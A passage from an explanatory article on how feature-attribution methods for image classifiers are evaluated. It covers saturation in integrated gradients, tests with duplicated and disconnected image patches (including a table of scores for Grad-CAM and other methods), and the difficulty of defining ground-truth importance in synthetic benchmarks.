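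All the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave blank maps on an even more saturated network, which matches brackets. Exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero if the output differs from its value at the baseline, so the calculation probably missed a very short interval in which the output rose.

### Duplicated and disconnected features

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) created redundancy in a network trained on ImageNet. They placed two patches on an image of random noise and adjusted the patches until either one alone produced the same output as both. They then measured the correlation between the two patches' scores across many such images. In a separate experiment, they added a patch that had no effect on the output and measured its share of the total score.

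| | Correlation between duplicates (higher is better) | Share given to the irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, so it tends to keep one duplicate and drop the other. Guided backpropagation appears to do best, but the second column supports a warning from Khakzar and colleagues that a method may mark both duplicates as important only because it marks everything as important.

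The correlation is also a poor measure of equal treatment. Suppose the two scores always add up to 1. If they are 0.51 and 0.49 on one image and 0.49 and 0.51 on the next, the split is nearly equal both times, but the correlation is −1. This effect could lower the correlation for integrated gradients, whose scores must add up to a fixed total, so its low correlation of 0.212 is weak evidence that it handles redundancy badly.

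DiFull, a test by Rao and colleagues, checks whether a method gives credit to pixels that cannot affect the output. It arranges four images in a grid and gives each its own classifier, which has no connection to the other three images. For the top left classifier, any score outside its own image is an error, even in the bottom right image, which belongs to the same class. The gradient methods and occlusion were almost perfect, because pixels with no connection to the classifier have a derivative of zero and removing them doesn't change its output.

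Grad-CAM and Score-CAM also highlighted the bottom right image. They give each feature map a single weight, so a pattern gets credit wherever it occurs. Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately, was the only relative of Grad-CAM that avoided the error.

The network had classified every image with a probability of at least 0.99, so DiFull shows that a gradient method can pass even when predictions are very confident. But DiFull doesn't test how a method distributes credit within the correct image, so a method that missed the animal because of internal saturation could still pass.

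### Who decides the right answer?

Recent benchmarks test one difficulty at a time. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial data with hand-built networks. One network computes "x1 or x2", whose inputs are redundant when both are true. Another tests the shift objection by adding certain inputs equally to every logit, so those inputs should score zero. If fur in the small classifier raised the logit for "no animal" as much as the tiger's, fur would score 1 for the tiger's logit but, correctly, 0 for the log-odds.

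Lee and colleagues build the networks by hand because a trained network may not follow the rule that generated its data. That is a risk for benchmarks such as *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which calculates the correct scores for each row of artificial tables. If a classifier has learned a shortcut, an accurate explanation of it will look wrong.

Even when a network is fully known, someone has to define what makes an input important. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance by the effect of changing an input, which favours methods that do the same. If the benchmark changed one input at a time, the correct score for both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) would be zero, and the equal split given by integrated gradients would count as an error.
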